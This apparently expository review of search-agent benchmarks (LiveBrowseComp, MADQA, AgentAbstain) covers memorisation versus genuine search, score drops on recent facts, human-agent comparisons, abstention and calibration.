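*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines whether agents find answers by searching or use search to confirm a guess. The researchers first gave six models BrowseComp questions without tools. They counted a question as answered if at least one of four attempts was correct. MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 20.4%. Counting four attempts makes these scores look high, since a model with a 10% chance on each independent attempt would score 34%.

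With search, MiniMax's score rose to 73.0% and DeepSeek's to 69.8%, but MiniMax had already answered far more questions correctly without search. The formula used earlier for TriviaQA, which corrects for what a model already knows, puts DeepSeek ahead, at 62% to MiniMax's 51%.

More than half of the agents' queries contained key information that had first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in a search result. When a search returned evidence for the answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

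Guessing and then checking is still a reasonable way to search. People do it too, and a user who gets a correct, confirmed answer has little reason to care whether the agent guessed it first. Guessing becomes a problem when someone uses the score to predict how the agent will do on facts it can't guess.

### Recent and obscure facts

To measure that directly, the researchers wrote 335 new questions for LiveBrowseComp, each with at least one clue that depends on something published in the previous 90 days. They started from regularly updated databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports results and earthquakes. They left out anything whose answer might soon change, as well as widely reported events, because companies can add those to a model soon after they happen.

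Reviewers then checked that the evidence supported the answer and looked for older pages that would make the recent ones unnecessary. They had language models propose other answers and rejected any question that more than one answer fitted. They also dropped a question if any of three people could solve it within 30 minutes.

Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, all eleven models scored much lower than on BrowseComp. The table gives the average percent accuracy over four attempts for eight of them.

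| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

All the models used the same simple agent program, without the methods that commercial agents use to summarise earlier searches. The scores in this table are therefore lower than those a company would report for the same model and are not comparable with the 90% figures.

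The new questions might just be harder, since their 30-minute rule was stricter than BrowseComp's ten-minute one. To test this, the researchers had people who had not written the questions try both sets, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and took about the same time on both. This is good evidence that the new questions are no harder for someone who doesn't already know the answers.

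Memory doesn't explain the size of each model's drop, though. MiniMax answered 44.5% of BrowseComp-Plus questions without search and GLM 5.1 answered 23.3%, but GLM 5.1's score fell slightly more on the recent questions. Prior knowledge can also help an agent without supplying the answer, for instance by suggesting which website to try. Search engines may also be worse at finding new and obscure pages with the queries that models write.

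The researchers' results only partly support their conclusion that BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict rankings on recent facts. The same three models lead both rankings, and the rank correlation is 0.74. Most of the disagreement comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which ranked last of the eleven models on BrowseComp but sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Without it, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.92. BrowseComp is therefore still useful for choosing among these models, but it is a poor guide to how often they will succeed.

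LiveBrowseComp removes most of the help that agents get from memory, but it still guarantees an answer. Reviewers confirmed that every question had exactly one short answer supported by web pages.

### People and agents with the same documents

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compares agents with people on a fixed collection of 800 PDF files, including financial reports, government records and restaurant menus. Its benchmark, MADQA, has 2,250 questions written by people. For example, one question asks for Minnesota's total excess revenue from building permits from 2014 to 2019. The agent has to find two reports, one covering the years up to 2018 and another covering 2019, and add up the figures.

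The answer's words must appear in the documents, much as in SQuAD, but the system has to search 18,619 pages to find them. Six models that saw only the questions answered 11.2% of them correctly on average, from 9.1% for Claude Haiku to 15.2% for GPT-5. The researchers attribute about 3 points of that average to lucky guesses between two options and the other 8 to memory. Since guessing and memory add so little, a score of 80% has to come mostly from the documents.

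The best agent, Gemini 3 Pro with keyword search, scored 82.2% on the 500 test questions. People using the same search tool also scored 82.2%, and people who received the right pages scored 99.4%. People could therefore answer almost all the questions from the right pages, but having to search for those pages lowered their score by 17 points.

People and Gemini had equal scores, but people alone solved 54 questions and Gemini alone solved 53. After their first query, people had answered about half of the questions correctly, compared with about 12% for Gemini, which caught up by searching more. When a search failed, people quickly tried something different, while agents often made only small changes to the query.

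The selection of the test questions puts the agents at a disadvantage in this comparison. To keep the benchmark difficult, the researchers reserved a fifth of the test set for questions that none of the models available to them could answer. This limits such models to about 80% whatever search tool they use. The researchers see the plateau near 80% as a limit of current search, but their selection of questions could account for much of the agents' plateau.

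Every MADQA question has an answer, so refusals count as errors. They made up 12.6% of the errors by agents with keyword search. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, declined to answer 48.2% of the questions, which the researchers take as a sign that it stopped searching too early.

### When there is nothing to find

None of these benchmarks includes questions without a findable answer. The closest thing to such a test is another experiment in *LiveBrowseComp*, which removed all the annotated evidence from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and let six agents search what was left. The agents averaged 6.2%, while the same models averaged 26.1% without searching. MiniMax scored 8.0% with searching and 44.5% without.

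The researchers regard this as a failure, because a good agent should keep a plausible answer when the search turns up nothing useful. But an agent that drops a guess because it finds no support for it may be doing what a careful user would want. The scores count only correct answers, so an agent that reports finding nothing gets the same zero as one that names the wrong person. Counting those two outcomes separately would make the experiment a proper test of abstention. Each question could appear once with its evidence and once without, as in MuSiQue's paired version.

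A fixed collection makes this practical. Researchers would still have to check the remaining documents, because some unlabelled ones may contain relevant information, as Chen, Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

BrowseComp provides one indirect measure, because it prompts agents to state how confident they are. Calibration error is the gap between this confidence and the agents' accuracy. Without search, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 both got fewer than 4% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions right, but their calibration errors were 74% and 12%. GPT-4.1 must usually have been confident in its wrong answers, while Claude mostly indicated that it was unsure, a difference that accuracy alone doesn't show.

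*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents that use software tools know when not to act, a related skill but not web search. It describes earlier research on abstention as limited to questions about text and a few individual settings, such as coding and robotics.

Other benchmarks don't assume a single short answer. *LiveBrowseComp* mentions two, WideSearch, which tests broad searches, and DeepSearchQA, whose makers aim to measure how comprehensive an agent's research is. When an agent has to find every item of some kind, it loses BrowseComp's signal for when to stop. Suppose ten companies meet a condition and the agent has found eight. All eight pass every check, and nothing on their pages shows that two are missing. The people who write the reference answer face the same problem, because they also have to decide when their list is complete.
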